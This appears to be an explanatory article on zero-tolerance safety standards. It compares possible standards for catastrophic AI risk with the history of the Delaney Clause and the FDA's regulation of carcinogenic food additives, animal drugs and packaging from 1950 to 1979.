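# Zero-tolerance standards for catastrophic AI risk and the precedent of the Delaney Clause

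## What a zero-tolerance standard is

A zero-tolerance standard allows no amount of a named risk, substance or act, whatever the benefit. Legislatures and agencies have written such rules for pesticide residues, illegal drugs and weapons in schools. The best-known American example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. In 1997, Sweden's parliament instead set a long-term goal for traffic policy of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. More recently, some critics of artificial intelligence have argued that any probability of human extinction from AI is unacceptable.

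In these cases, "zero" can refer to a probability, a measured amount, an act or a goal. A person can sensibly support a zero standard for one of these while rejecting it for the others.

### Hazard, probability and risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can justify the claim that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A bottle of bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely someone is to drink it and how badly it would hurt them. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from Britain's product-safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Specialists have never settled on a single wording. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven definitions of risk, and treats probability combined with severity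 as one way to describe a risk, not as the risk itself.

Probability also has more than one meaning. It can be a frequency, which is the share of trials in which an event would occur if the trials went on forever. Nobody can observe that share, so people estimate it from the trials they have. Probability can also be a degree of belief, which expresses how sure someone is that an event will occur. In an example from Aven and colleagues, someone who gives an event a probability of 5% is as uncertain about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are red. A probability of zero corresponds to an urn with no red balls. A laboratory can estimate a frequency by counting tumours in rats, but there is no series of trials for extinction from AI, so any probability given for it, including zero, is a degree of belief.

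Risk tolerance is the most risk a person or organisation will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' written safety policies, recommends that companies state their tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. It gave one developer 4% on this item, partly because the company had promised only to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level.

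A tolerance of zero avoids that vagueness, but it is much stricter than the ordinary meaning of safety. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as without unacceptable risk. American food law has a similar general standard. According to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the general requirement that additives be safe as "reasonable certainty of no harm", which nobody took to mean zero risk.

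### Four readings of zero

A zero-risk standard, the strictest reading of zero tolerance, allows an activity only if its probability of causing the harm is zero. Test results alone can never show that an activity meets this standard. If a substance causes tumours in a fraction *p* of animals, the chance that a test on *n* animals produces no tumours is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. A test that finds no tumours in 1,000 rats is therefore compatible with a true risk of almost 3 in 1,000. Testing more rats lowers that figure, but never to zero.

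A claim of zero risk could be justified by a reason why the harm cannot happen, such as a threshold dose below which the substance has no effect. Regulators presume that carcinogens have no such threshold, as the legal scholar Cross (1997) points out in *The Consequences of Consensus*. On that presumption, any amount carries some risk, which partly explains why zero once looked like the natural limit for carcinogens.

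**Zero detectable amount.** Pesticide law uses the word "tolerance" for the legal maximum of a residue on a food, so a "zero tolerance" is a maximum of zero. It means that "no amount of the pesticide chemical may remain" on a raw crop when the grower offers it for shipment (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The grounds for setting one include that nobody has reliably determined a safe level in the diet of two animal species, or that the chemical causes cancer (FindLaw, 2025). The section was still in force in October 2026 (eCFR, *Tolerances and Exemptions for Pesticide Chemical Residues in Food*, 2026).

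An inspector, however, can act only on what a test finds. In practice "no amount" becomes "no detectable amount", so the strictness of the rule depends on the detection limit, the smallest amount a test can reliably find. Some policies refer to detection explicitly. In 1976 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, called for "no detectable exposure levels for proven carcinogens". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compare this policy to the Delaney Clause.

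A conduct ban forbids an act outright, so the enforcer has to establish only what someone did, not how likely it was to cause harm. At one American school, a ten-year-old girl found a small knife that her mother had packed with her lunch so that she could slice her apple. She gave it to her teacher as soon as she noticed it, but the school suspended her for bringing a weapon. Such a ban is easy to apply because the enforcer doesn't have to assess the danger in each case, but this also leads to results like the girl's suspension.

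**Zero as a goal.** An aspirational zero guides design over the long term, and missing it does not trigger a ban. Sweden, which aims to eliminate road deaths, keeps building roundabouts and median barriers but does not close its roads after a year with fatal crashes. Some such goals are reachable. The World Health Organization declared the world free of smallpox in 1980, after a campaign to eliminate the disease worldwide.

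### Rules that allow some risk

Most safety regulation does not set a zero-tolerance standard. One common alternative is a numeric ceiling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year and exactly met that ceiling would have one such failure every ten years on average. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, under a principle known as ALARP, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further reduction would be out of proportion to the gain.

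A ceiling can permit nontrivial risks. The National Academies note that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has described the risks that remain under its limits as acceptable but has never claimed that they are insignificant.

A negligible-risk standard is more demanding, since it exempts only risks below some very small number. The idea comes from *de minimis*, a legal phrase for matters too trivial to deserve a court's time. A de minimis risk is so small that the law may ignore it. The National Academies distinguish two uses of the concept. A regulator can set the permitted level of a substance at the de minimis point, or can conclude that a whole class of small risks needs no standard. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency usually use a threshold of one extra case per million people over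 a 70-year lifetime. If each of some 340 million Americans bore exactly that risk, there would be about 340 extra cases over 70 years, or about five a year.

If a risk is small, that can also limit what a regulator may do. According to lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision required regulators to show a significant risk before limiting a chemical in the workplace. Under a zero-tolerance standard, the size of the risk would not matter.

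The remaining approach is to weigh risk against benefit. Cost-benefit analysis, the most familiar version, compares the expected losses and gains of each option. It sets no fixed limit on risk, so a large risk can be acceptable if the gain is large enough, and a tiny risk can be unacceptable if it brings no benefit. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty because it doesn't deal well with harms that are hard to quantify.

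### One substance under seven rules

An invented preservative, halvorin, shows how much these rules differ. Bakers add it to wheat bread to stop mould. Large doses cause tumours in rats. Most of it breaks down in the oven, leaving 2 parts per billion in the finished loaf, which is below the 10 parts per billion that the best available test can detect. Toxicologists estimate that eating the bread every day for a lifetime adds a cancer risk of 1 in 5 million. Without halvorin, a toxin from the mould would add a cancer risk of 1 in 500,000. Rye naturally contains the same trace of halvorin.

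| Rule | Verdict on the bread | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zero probability of cancer | Forbidden | Proof that halvorin cannot cause cancer at this dose |
| Zero detectable amount | Allowed | A test that can find 2 parts per billion |
| Ban on adding anything that gives animals tumours | Forbidden | Evidence that the rat study was wrong |
| Zero as a goal | Allowed while bakers look for a replacement | Nothing; a missed goal means more work |
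| Ceiling of 5 parts per billion | Allowed | A residue above the ceiling |
| Negligible-risk standard of one in a million | Allowed | A new estimate above one in a million |
| Weighing risk against benefit | Allowed | A harmless preservative that works as well |

The zero-risk standard and the conduct ban both forbid the wheat bread. The zero-risk standard also forbids rye, because it prohibits any probability of cancer, but the conduct ban allows rye because no baker has added anything to it. Under the detection rule, bread can become illegal when a laboratory buys a better instrument, even though the bread and its risk haven't changed. Both of the rules that forbid halvorin leave people who eat the bread with ten times the cancer risk, because neither accounts for the mould.

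### Frontier AI, superintelligence and extinction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a broader definition that also includes leading specialised models and the software agents and robots built on them. The report sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the systems that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Because this definition compares AI with people, its threshold stays roughly fixed, and no existing system meets it.

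All four readings of zero also apply to AI. A zero-risk standard would allow a model only if its probability of causing extinction were zero. A detection rule would allow any model in which testers found no dangerous capability. A conduct ban could forbid building superintelligence. An aspirational zero would commit developers to keep reducing the risk while they continue building.

AI companies do not currently apply any of the four zeros. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require a company to add specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of ability. The thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, so nobody has to estimate how likely a harm is. Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. A standard of "no added risk" over such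 a baseline is weaker than any of the four. If the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can climb while each new model appears to add little.

Extinction risk is the probability that a given cause, here AI, kills all humans. The World Internet Conference treats "catastrophic and existential risks" as a separate class because their consequences are widespread and hard to reverse. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to compensate victims or correct the rules. Societies have generally improved food and aircraft regulation by learning from accidents they survived.

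Derek Parfit also made a relevant philosophical argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole human future. He thought most people would believe the opposite. Expected death tolls don't capture this difference. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 8,000, yet few would call the two equivalent. Aven and colleagues include expected consequences among the possible measures of risk, but add that the suitability of any such measure depends on the situation. These points explain why the limits that regulators use for bread or aircraft may not transfer to extinction risk,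 though they don't establish that the acceptable probability of extinction is zero.

### Coherence, enforcement and self-defeat

Whether a zero-tolerance standard is worth having, for food additives or for AI, depends partly on whether it is coherent. A ban on conduct is at least possible to obey, because a person can always refrain from an act, but a zero-risk standard may not be. If every available choice, including doing nothing, carries some probability of the harm, the standard forbids them all.

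Enforcing a zero-tolerance standard requires something that an inspector can observe, such as a residue, a tumour or a forbidden act. The harmful event is at least clear for food additives, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is still unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should be trying to identify.

Finally, a zero-tolerance standard can defeat its own purpose by increasing another risk, as with halvorin and the mould. Risk analysts call this a risk trade-off. People seem to favour eliminating a risk even when another option would clearly prevent more harm. Researchers described two hazardous sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four, and asked people to rank three clean-up plans. Two of the plans prevented six cancers a year. The third prevented only five but eliminated all four at the second site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least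 one of the other two.

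## How Congress banned cancer-causing additives, 1950 to 1960

In 1950 the FDA could not require a company to test a chemical before adding it to food. If the agency suspected an ingredient was harmful, it had to ask the Department of Justice to go to court, usually to seize the food. Richard Merrill's *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978), a guide to these laws by a former chief counsel of the FDA, describes how Congress replaced this arrangement with a licensing system, in which the FDA must find an additive safe before anyone may use it. The ban on carcinogens was a late addition to that system, and the FDA at first opposed it.

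### The Delaney Committee and the 1954 pesticide law

From 1950 to 1952 James Delaney, a Democratic congressman from New York, chaired a House committee that investigated chemicals in food and cosmetics. Its June 1952 report included testimony from the National Cancer Institute that many chemicals cause cancer in animals. The institute wanted additives tested for this effect in several species before approval. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) points to a tension in the committee's report. The committee wanted answers about any "alien material" that might reach the food supply "in any amount", but it also believed that farmers who took proper care could use poisonous pesticides without endangering consumers.

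Thomas Abernethy, a congressman from Mississippi, filed a minority report that proposed separate rules for pesticides and additives. He wrote that farmers used pesticides "from necessity and not by choice". Many in Congress came to agree, because pesticides protected the food supply, whereas many additives seemed only to make food look better or cost less to produce. The National Research Council says the distinction may lack strong factual support, and even A. L. Miller, the Nebraska congressman who sponsored the pesticide bill, said that some additives were essential. The distinction also concerns only a chemical's benefits, not its danger.

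The Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954 required the FDA to weigh risk against benefit when setting tolerances for residues on raw crops. The tolerances had to protect public health, but the agency also had to consider the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economic food supply", people's exposure to related poisons from other sources, and the Secretary of Agriculture's opinion of how useful the pesticide was. The law had no special rule for cancer. Farm groups, pesticide makers and the FDA all supported it, and the House passed it without debate.

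The following year the FDA ruled on Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide. It had first set a tolerance of zero, but raised it to one part per million after an expert committee concluded that this much residue would be harmless. Delaney objected that the decision had opened the door to carcinogens in food, "even if only a little", and wanted the door "slammed shut and locked", as Merrill recounts in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988). The FDA lowered the tolerance back to zero in December 1958, after further feeding studies.

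### How the cancer clause entered the 1958 bill

In July 1957 a House subcommittee began hearings on nine proposals to regulate additives. Delaney's bill would have banned any additive that caused cancer in animals, regardless of how it was tested. Marion Folsom, who headed the FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), pointed out that scientists could produce cancer in animals by injecting them with sugar, olive oil or tannic acid, a component of many foods. Read literally, Delaney's bill could have kept these ingredients out of food.

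George Larrick, the FDA commissioner, argued that the clause was also unnecessary. HEW's own bill would keep out any additive until adequate evidence showed that it would not cause cancer in people "under the conditions of use proposed", and he saw no more reason to mention cancer than "a host of other disorders". But HEW's wording, unlike Delaney's, might one day have allowed the FDA to approve a small amount of a carcinogen, if scientists had found a way to show that the amount was harmless.

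Scientists disagreed about whether anyone could show that a dose of a carcinogen was safe. William Smith of the Sloan-Kettering Institute, a cancer research centre, testified that nobody could set a safe dose with confidence. Maurice Seevers of the University of Michigan argued that every substance, carcinogens included, has a dose with no effect, and that Congress should not restrict the discretion of the people who judged the evidence. Francis Ray of the University of Florida accepted that some carcinogens might have a safe dose but was sure that others did not. He recommended assuming, "at least tentatively", that none did.

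The bill had no cancer clause when the House committee published its report on 28 July 1958, but Delaney persuaded the committee to add one before the House debate on 13 August. Elliot Richardson, an assistant secretary at HEW, had written that the department would not object to a mention of cancer if it would "allay any lingering apprehension", and had suggested narrower wording that dealt with the injection problem. The National Research Council infers that the committee badly wanted Delaney's support. The committee acted so hastily that the prepared remarks of its chairman, Oren Harris, described the bill without the clause. Miller protested that nobody could administer the clause. Harris answered that the FDA would ask Congress for clarification if it had difficulty. The Senate approved the bill ten days later without discussing the clause on the floor, and it became law on 6 September.

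A Senate committee had reported that the bill meant the same "with or without" the Delaney Clause, and that the FDA agreed. If that were right, the FDA could still have approved a carcinogen at a dose it could show to be harmless. Merrill finds this hard to believe, because the clause forbids the FDA from finding a carcinogen safe, which the rest of the law would allow. He suggests that officials may have been playing down a concession, or that nobody had thought the conflict through.

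### What the clause forbids

In the *Food Additives Amendment of 1958*, Congress set a general rule that the FDA may approve an additive only if the evidence establishes that its proposed use will be safe. The Delaney Clause, a proviso to that rule, forbids the agency to treat an additive as safe if it finds that eating the substance causes cancer in people or animals. The ban also applies if "tests which are appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives" show that the additive induces cancer in either.

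An additive is a substance whose intended use makes it, or can reasonably be expected to make it, part of a food directly or indirectly. A chemical that seeps out of packaging can therefore count. Congress excluded pesticides on raw crops, uses that the government had approved under earlier food and meat laws, and substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, such as sugar and salt. For ingredients in use before 1958, experts could base that judgement on long experience. The clause also does not cover carcinogens that occur naturally in a food.

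Congress did not define "induce cancer", so FDA scientists have to decide whether benign tumours count, and whether a substance that merely aggravates an existing condition has induced the cancer that follows. They compare animals that received the substance with others that did not, and one unexplained tumour would not be enough. The word "appropriate" also lets them judge whether to count tests in which the animals did not eat the substance. According to Merrill's 1978 guide, the FDA would ordinarily reject such tests, including those that injected animals with sugar or olive oil.

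For harms other than cancer, the FDA considers how much of an additive people will probably eat, the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and suitable safety factors, and can then set a maximum amount. Once it finds that an additive induces cancer, it has no further scientific judgement to make, because neither the dose nor the benefit matters. The clause therefore bans conduct rather than setting a zero-risk standard for food.

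### Pesticides in processed food

The exclusion for raw crops left open how to treat a residue once a factory turns the crop into flour, juice or canned food. In 1955 the FDA had issued a regulation accepting such residues if they stayed within the limit for the raw crop. In 1956 Sunkist Growers, a farmers' cooperative, proposed putting a rule like this into the additives law, and HEW included one in its own bill the next year. Congress enacted the rule in 1958, in the same Act as the Delaney Clause. It is known as the flow-through provision because approval of a residue on the crop carries over to the processed food.

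To qualify for the exemption, the manufacturer must remove as much of the residue as good manufacturing practice allows, and the concentration in the ready-to-eat food must not exceed the tolerance for the raw crop. Suppose the tolerance for a carcinogenic pesticide on tomatoes is 2 parts per million. Canned tomatoes with 1 part per million are legal. But if boiling the tomatoes down to a paste raises the concentration to 5 parts per million, the exemption no longer applies, so the residue counts as a food additive and the Delaney Clause prohibits it.

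Delaney's own bill contained no such provision. The National Research Council found no sign that Congress noticed how the two rules would interact. Members thought they had settled the pesticide issue in 1954, and they added the cancer clause at the last minute. The FDA preferred to weigh the risks of pesticides against their benefits, so it had little reason to draw attention to the loophole.

### Cranberries and colours

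On 9 November 1959, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, Folsom's successor Arthur Flemming announced that the FDA wanted to halt sales of cranberries grown in Washington and Oregon in 1958 and 1959. *A Nation without Cranberry Sauce!* (Carl Anthony Online, 2014) quotes his reason as "possible contamination" by the weedkiller aminotriazole. Earlier tests had suggested that the chemical suppressed thyroid function in rats and led to tumours, according to Becky Little at History.com. President Eisenhower had applesauce at Thanksgiving, while Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy ate cranberries on the campaign trail, according to the University of Florida's agricultural institute (UF/IFAS, 2024).

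The Delaney Clause did not apply to the warning, although Little links the two. Aminotriazole on fresh cranberries was a pesticide on a raw crop, which Congress had excluded from the definition of an additive. *The Great Cranberry Scare of 1959*, from In the Past Lane, therefore calls Flemming's reading of the clause incorrect. The FDA could still act against contaminated fruit because the 1954 law prohibited any pesticide residue on a crop unless it conformed to a tolerance. The episode seems to have affected the next law. Merrill infers from the 1960 hearings that the cranberries, along with residues of the synthetic hormone DES in poultry, may have hardened Flemming's views on carcinogens.

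The Color Additive Amendments of 1960 mainly loosened the law. In 1958 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FDA could not approve a coal-tar colour that was toxic to animals, even for use in harmless amounts. Since almost any substance is toxic in a large enough dose, the ruling threatened nearly every colour in use. Congress now let the FDA approve toxic colours at safe levels, but made an exception for carcinogens. This time HEW asked for the cancer clause. The Senate passed its bill without the clause, then accepted it after the House added it. The 1960 ban also covers dyes in drugs and cosmetics, and has no exemption for colours that experts generally recognise as safe. Congress added a third version of the clause, for animal drugs, in 1968.

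### Flemming's case and its critics

Flemming's main argument was that nobody knew "how to establish a safe dose of any cancer-producing substance". He did not claim to have shown that no safe dose existed. Animal tests of the time could hardly settle the question, because laboratories used large doses to make up for having few animals and short tests. Testing a low dose directly would have been impractical, because by the formula in the previous section, ruling out a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 tumour-free rats.

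He also argued that because people were already exposed to some carcinogens inadvertently, it was more important to keep out the ones manufacturers added on purpose. "Why should we take that risk?" he asked. This argument is most persuasive when the additive has little benefit. Delaney told the committee that colours had no value except "eye appeal", though a witness from the drug industry pointed out that they help patients tell their medicines apart.

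Flemming accepted that the science might change. If researchers found a sound way to set tolerances for carcinogens, HEW would ask Congress for authority to use it. He thought the matter important enough that elected representatives should examine the evidence before the FDA could relax the rule.

Many scientists and industry representatives wanted Congress to give the FDA more discretion immediately. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later collected their testimony in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Edward Matson of the drug company Abbott Laboratories wrote that most experts accepted that carcinogens have a threshold dose in animals. But he conceded that nobody could yet predict the human threshold from the animal one, which was close to Flemming's point. Other witnesses proposed letting the Secretary permit a minute amount if a group of scientists judged it "probably without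 hazard".

A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee issued a report while the House was considering the bill. The panel thought it was foolish to ban a useful chemical that caused cancer in animals only at very high doses, and it expected that scientists would eventually be able to estimate the risk from tiny doses. Until then, it wanted the FDA to apply a "rule of reason", and it recommended amending the existing law if necessary to allow this.

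Critics also called the ban inconsistent, since ordinary food contains carcinogens too. A vice-president of the drug company Eli Lilly listed coffee, tea, milk, eggs and sugars among the substances that studies had linked to cancer in animals. A witness from Consumers Union answered that weak carcinogens in natural foods did not justify allowing them in additives.

The House committee rejected every proposal to let the FDA set tolerances for carcinogens, because they would "weaken the present anticancer clause". After both chambers approved the bill, Senator Jacob Javits got two colleagues to agree on the record that the FDA should follow the rule of reason. They did not say whether this meant interpreting test results sensibly or permitting small doses, and the D.C. Circuit later gave the exchange little weight.

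### Whether the ban was reasonable at the time

Given what was known in 1960, the ban was easier to defend for colours than for food additives in general. Cancer was killing about 250,000 Americans a year, nobody could say how much of a carcinogen was safe, and several members of Congress thought the public would easily manage without a few dyes. The D.C. Circuit found an absolute rule understandable for these reasons and because Congress expected to be able to correct a mistake. Congress had reason to expect the ban to reach more than a handful of substances. An industry group told the court that scientists had known of only four human carcinogens in 1958, but the clause also covered substances that caused cancer only in animals, and the National Cancer Institute had told Delaney's committee in the early 1950s that there were many of those.

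Flemming's premise does not fully justify the rule that Congress wrote. Not knowing a safe dose is a reason for caution with any carcinogen, including a pesticide on an apple, for which Congress allowed a tolerance. Nor does it justify ignoring what would replace a banned substance. A manufacturer barred from using a weakly carcinogenic dye might switch to one that was more dangerous in some other way, because the FDA could accept some risk from substances that did not cause cancer. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that anyone had pointed this out to the legislators.

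Later research partly supported both sides. According to the court, the evidence by 1987 suggested that chemicals that initiate tumours have no threshold, while those that only promote tumour growth have one. Ray had allowed for such differences when he called his no-safe-dose rule tentative. Congress made the rule binding in 1958 and set no date to review it.

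## How better detection widened the ban, 1960 to 1979

The FDA seldom used the Delaney Clause in its early years. Few companies asked the agency to approve an additive that had caused cancer in animals, and by 1988, according to Merrill, it had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. But the clause came to cover many more substances between 1958 and 1979, even though Congress barely changed its wording. Analytical chemists were detecting smaller and smaller residues in food, and toxicologists were testing more chemicals and finding more that caused cancer in animals.

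### Smaller residues

In the early 1950s chemists often measured pesticide residues by comparing the colour of a treated sample with that of a reference solution. They usually reported anything below 0.05 parts per million as zero, "in all good faith". Chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components before measuring them, then made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. In 1979 HEW reported that the smallest measurable amount of some chemicals had fallen by a factor of up to ten million since 1930.

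Better detection raised the number of chemicals found in food and drinking water, but the higher counts do not show that either had become more contaminated. Between 1980 and 1982, FDA researchers analysed 120 food items and found residues of 60 chemicals. For 39 of these, the residues were below 50 parts per billion, so Merrill estimates that the methods of 1955 would probably have missed nearly two-thirds of the list. The Environmental Protection Agency had found 253 organic chemicals in drinking water by 1973 and more than 700 by 1979.

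### Animal drugs and the "no residue" rule

Livestock drugs were the one area where Congress wrote detection into the ban. Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster. Scientists already knew in 1958 that it caused cancer in animals. The FDA had approved some companies' DES products before then, assuming they left no measurable residue in meat, and those approvals survived the new law. Other companies could not get approval because the Delaney Clause applied to animal feed, which counts as food. Farmers could still use DES, so the ban only protected the existing suppliers from competition.

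Congress removed this inequity in 1962 with an exception known as the DES proviso. It lets the FDA approve a carcinogenic feed additive if the additive does not harm the animals and if "no residue" will be found in their meat, milk or eggs "by methods of examination prescribed or approved" by the government. According to the Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), Abraham Ribicoff, the HEW Secretary, assured Congress that the basic principle of the ban would remain "unimpaired". Leonor Sullivan, a congresswoman from Missouri, doubted this and warned that new tests too often revealed residues that earlier ones had missed. The government had once approved a hormone for chickens, then found residues in the skin and spent $10 million taking the birds off the market. The House rejected her amendment to delete the proviso.

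Suppose, for example, that a growth drug causes cancer in rats and leaves 0.5 parts per billion in beef liver. The FDA approves a test with a detection limit of 100 parts per billion, about the limit of DES tests in 1958. Inspectors find nothing, so in law the liver contains no residue. The FDA then adopts a new test that can detect 0.1 parts per billion. The next inspector finds the 0.5 parts per billion, the proviso no longer applies, and the Delaney Clause bans the drug. A 100-gram serving contains 50 billionths of a gram of the drug at both inspections. Farmers could try to comply by stopping the drug earlier before slaughter, but they would need to cut the residue by more than 80%, and a more sensitive test might detect what remained.

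DES followed a similar pattern. Until 1971, tests found no DES in beef liver if farmers had stopped using it 48 hours before slaughter. New tests that year did find some, and the FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. By mid-1972 the new tests were finding more residues despite the longer wait, so the agency withdrew approval for DES in feed. Farmers also implanted DES under the animals' skin. Studies with radioactively labelled DES found traces 120 days after implantation, and in 1973 the FDA withdrew approval for implants too. The agency lost in court in 1974, had to reinstate DES, and did not finally remove it until 1979.

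In 1971 doctors linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, although those women took far more of it than anyone would get from beef. But the FDA's detection rule did not distinguish DES from a much weaker carcinogen. By 1970 the agency generally required a test that could detect 2 parts per billion, whatever the drug, even though that amount might carry almost no risk for one drug and be a serious concern for another. The agency also could not insist on a literal zero, because even at one part per trillion, 100 grams of liver would contain about 200 billion molecules of DES.

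In 1973 the FDA therefore proposed to choose a level of cancer risk first and use it to decide how sensitive a test had to be. Its scientists would use animal studies to estimate the concentration of a drug in the whole diet that corresponded to that risk over a lifetime. They would then adjust for how much of the diet came from treated animals. For example, if the chosen risk corresponded to 1 part per billion of the whole diet, and meat made up a third of the diet, the meat could contain 3 parts per billion. The manufacturer would have to supply a test that could reliably measure that amount. The FDA first proposed a risk of one in 100 million, but in 1977 it settled on one in a million, saying that this would not significantly compromise public health. A court set the 1977 regulation aside because the agency had not let the public comment on its changes, and the FDA did not issue a lasting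 version until 1987.

The FDA's 1987 version went further than the earlier ones. Under the 1979 proposal, the approved test still had to find nothing, as Merrill's 1978 guide notes. The 1987 version defined "no residue" as any amount up to the one-in-a-million risk level, so the FDA could detect a carcinogen in meat and still conclude that the meat contained no residue.

The Department of Justice rejected this definition in 1995. It agreed that the FDA could use the one-in-a-million level to decide whether a test was sensitive enough, and that the agency did not have to adopt more sensitive tests as they became available. But it concluded that the exception no longer applied once an approved test found any residue, however small, because Congress had let the FDA choose the test but not decide what counted as a negative result. In a footnote, the Department conceded that the FDA could get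 practically the same outcome by approving a test that could detect residues only down to the level of insignificant risk.

The FDA took seven years to comply. In FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), the agency deleted the definition but kept one in a million as the benchmark for how sensitive a test must be. Applied to the invented drug, with 0.5 parts per billion in the liver and a one-in-a-million level of 3 parts per billion, the two rules give these results:

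| Detection limit of the proposed test | What it finds in the liver | Under the 1987 rule | Since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 parts per billion | Nothing | Test rejected as too weak | Test rejected as too weak |
| 1 part per billion | Nothing | Drug allowed | Drug allowed |
| 0.1 parts per billion | 0.5 parts per billion | Drug allowed | Drug forbidden |

The current rule follows the statute's wording more closely than the old one did, but it gives manufacturers a reason to offer a test that is only just good enough. The FDA expected the change to cost companies very little, though it acknowledged that some might have to stop giving animals a drug further ahead of slaughter. Nobody commented on the proposal.

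An approved test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. Carbadox, a drug that pig farmers use to treat dysentery and speed up growth, causes cancer in laboratory animals. The test that the FDA approved in 1998 measured a harmless residue of the drug, whose level was supposed to show when the carcinogenic residues had dropped far enough. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Carbadox*, later data showed that the carcinogenic residues lasted longer than the agency had known and that the harmless residue did not reliably indicate their level. The FDA revoked the test in November 2023. Without an approved test, carbadox no longer meets the terms of the proviso, but farmers may use it until the agency completes a separate procedure to withdraw it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that the drug was still on the market.

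### Chemicals from packaging

Packaging has no such proviso. As many as 10,000 substances in wrappers, bottles, factory equipment and cleaning products touch food, and small amounts can end up in it. Most count as food additives, and many are known or suspected carcinogens. Merrill predicted in his 1978 guide that the Delaney Clause would be most disruptive here, because chemists were finding traces of materials once thought unable to migrate into food.

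The test case was a plastic bottle that Monsanto made from acrylonitrile. By 1977 Coca-Cola was ready to start selling soft drinks in it. Manufacturing links acrylonitrile molecules into long chains, but a few stay loose in the bottle wall and can seep into the drink. In 1975 the FDA had allowed up to 300 parts per billion in the drink. It suspended that approval in 1977, partly because early results from animal studies suggested that acrylonitrile might cause tumours and birth defects.

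Monsanto then produced a new bottle with only 3.3 parts per million of loose acrylonitrile in its wall, compared with the 1975 limit of 80. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the liquid. Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner, banned the bottle anyway. Older bottles had leaked roughly in proportion to the loose acrylonitrile in their walls, so he inferred that the new one leaked too, in amounts too small to detect. Monsanto's expert suggested that the proportion might not hold at very low levels, because the plastic might bind the last few molecules too tightly for them to escape. Kennedy called this speculative. As the parties presented the case, the tests of the time could neither prove nor refute the expert's suggestion under normal conditions of use.

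By the time the D.C. Circuit decided the case, chemists had made the test a hundred times more sensitive. Judge Leventhal (1979), in *Monsanto Company, Petitioner, v. Donald Kennedy*, noted that they could now detect 0.1 parts per billion. The court had asked both sides for any new data after the oral argument, and in light of those data Monsanto stopped disputing that acrylonitrile migrated from the bottle with 3.3 parts per million in its wall. It now argued that none would migrate from a bottle with less than 0.1 parts per million. Kennedy's inference had been right for the bottle he considered, though the expert's theory might still have been right for bottles containing less acrylonitrile.

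The court upheld Kennedy's finding on the existing bottle but sent the case back to him, because he seemed to think that the migration of "any amount" made a material an additive. Any two substances in contact diffuse into each other a little, so on Kennedy's reading almost all packaging would be an additive. Leventhal held that the FDA must determine "with a fair degree of confidence" that a material migrates in "more than insignificant amounts". The commissioner could also disregard an amount so small that it raised no public health concern.

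This partly freed the law from the detection limit. The FDA could regulate an undetected residue if it could predict it from reliable data, and it could ignore a detected one. But the ruling was about what counts as a food additive. The FDA had not relied on the Delaney Clause, and Merrill doubts that the judges realised they were dealing with a carcinogen. The FDA approved Monsanto's bottle in 1984. The main legal dispute of the 1980s was whether the agency could also ignore a tiny risk from an additive that it had found to cause cancer.

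### More chemicals tested, at higher doses

The legal status of artificial sweeteners changed because toxicologists found tumours in rats, not because detection improved. Manufacturers added sweeteners on purpose, in amounts that were easy to measure. Diet drinks contained about 400 parts per million of saccharin, at least 40,000 times the concentration of acrylonitrile that worried the FDA in bottled drinks.

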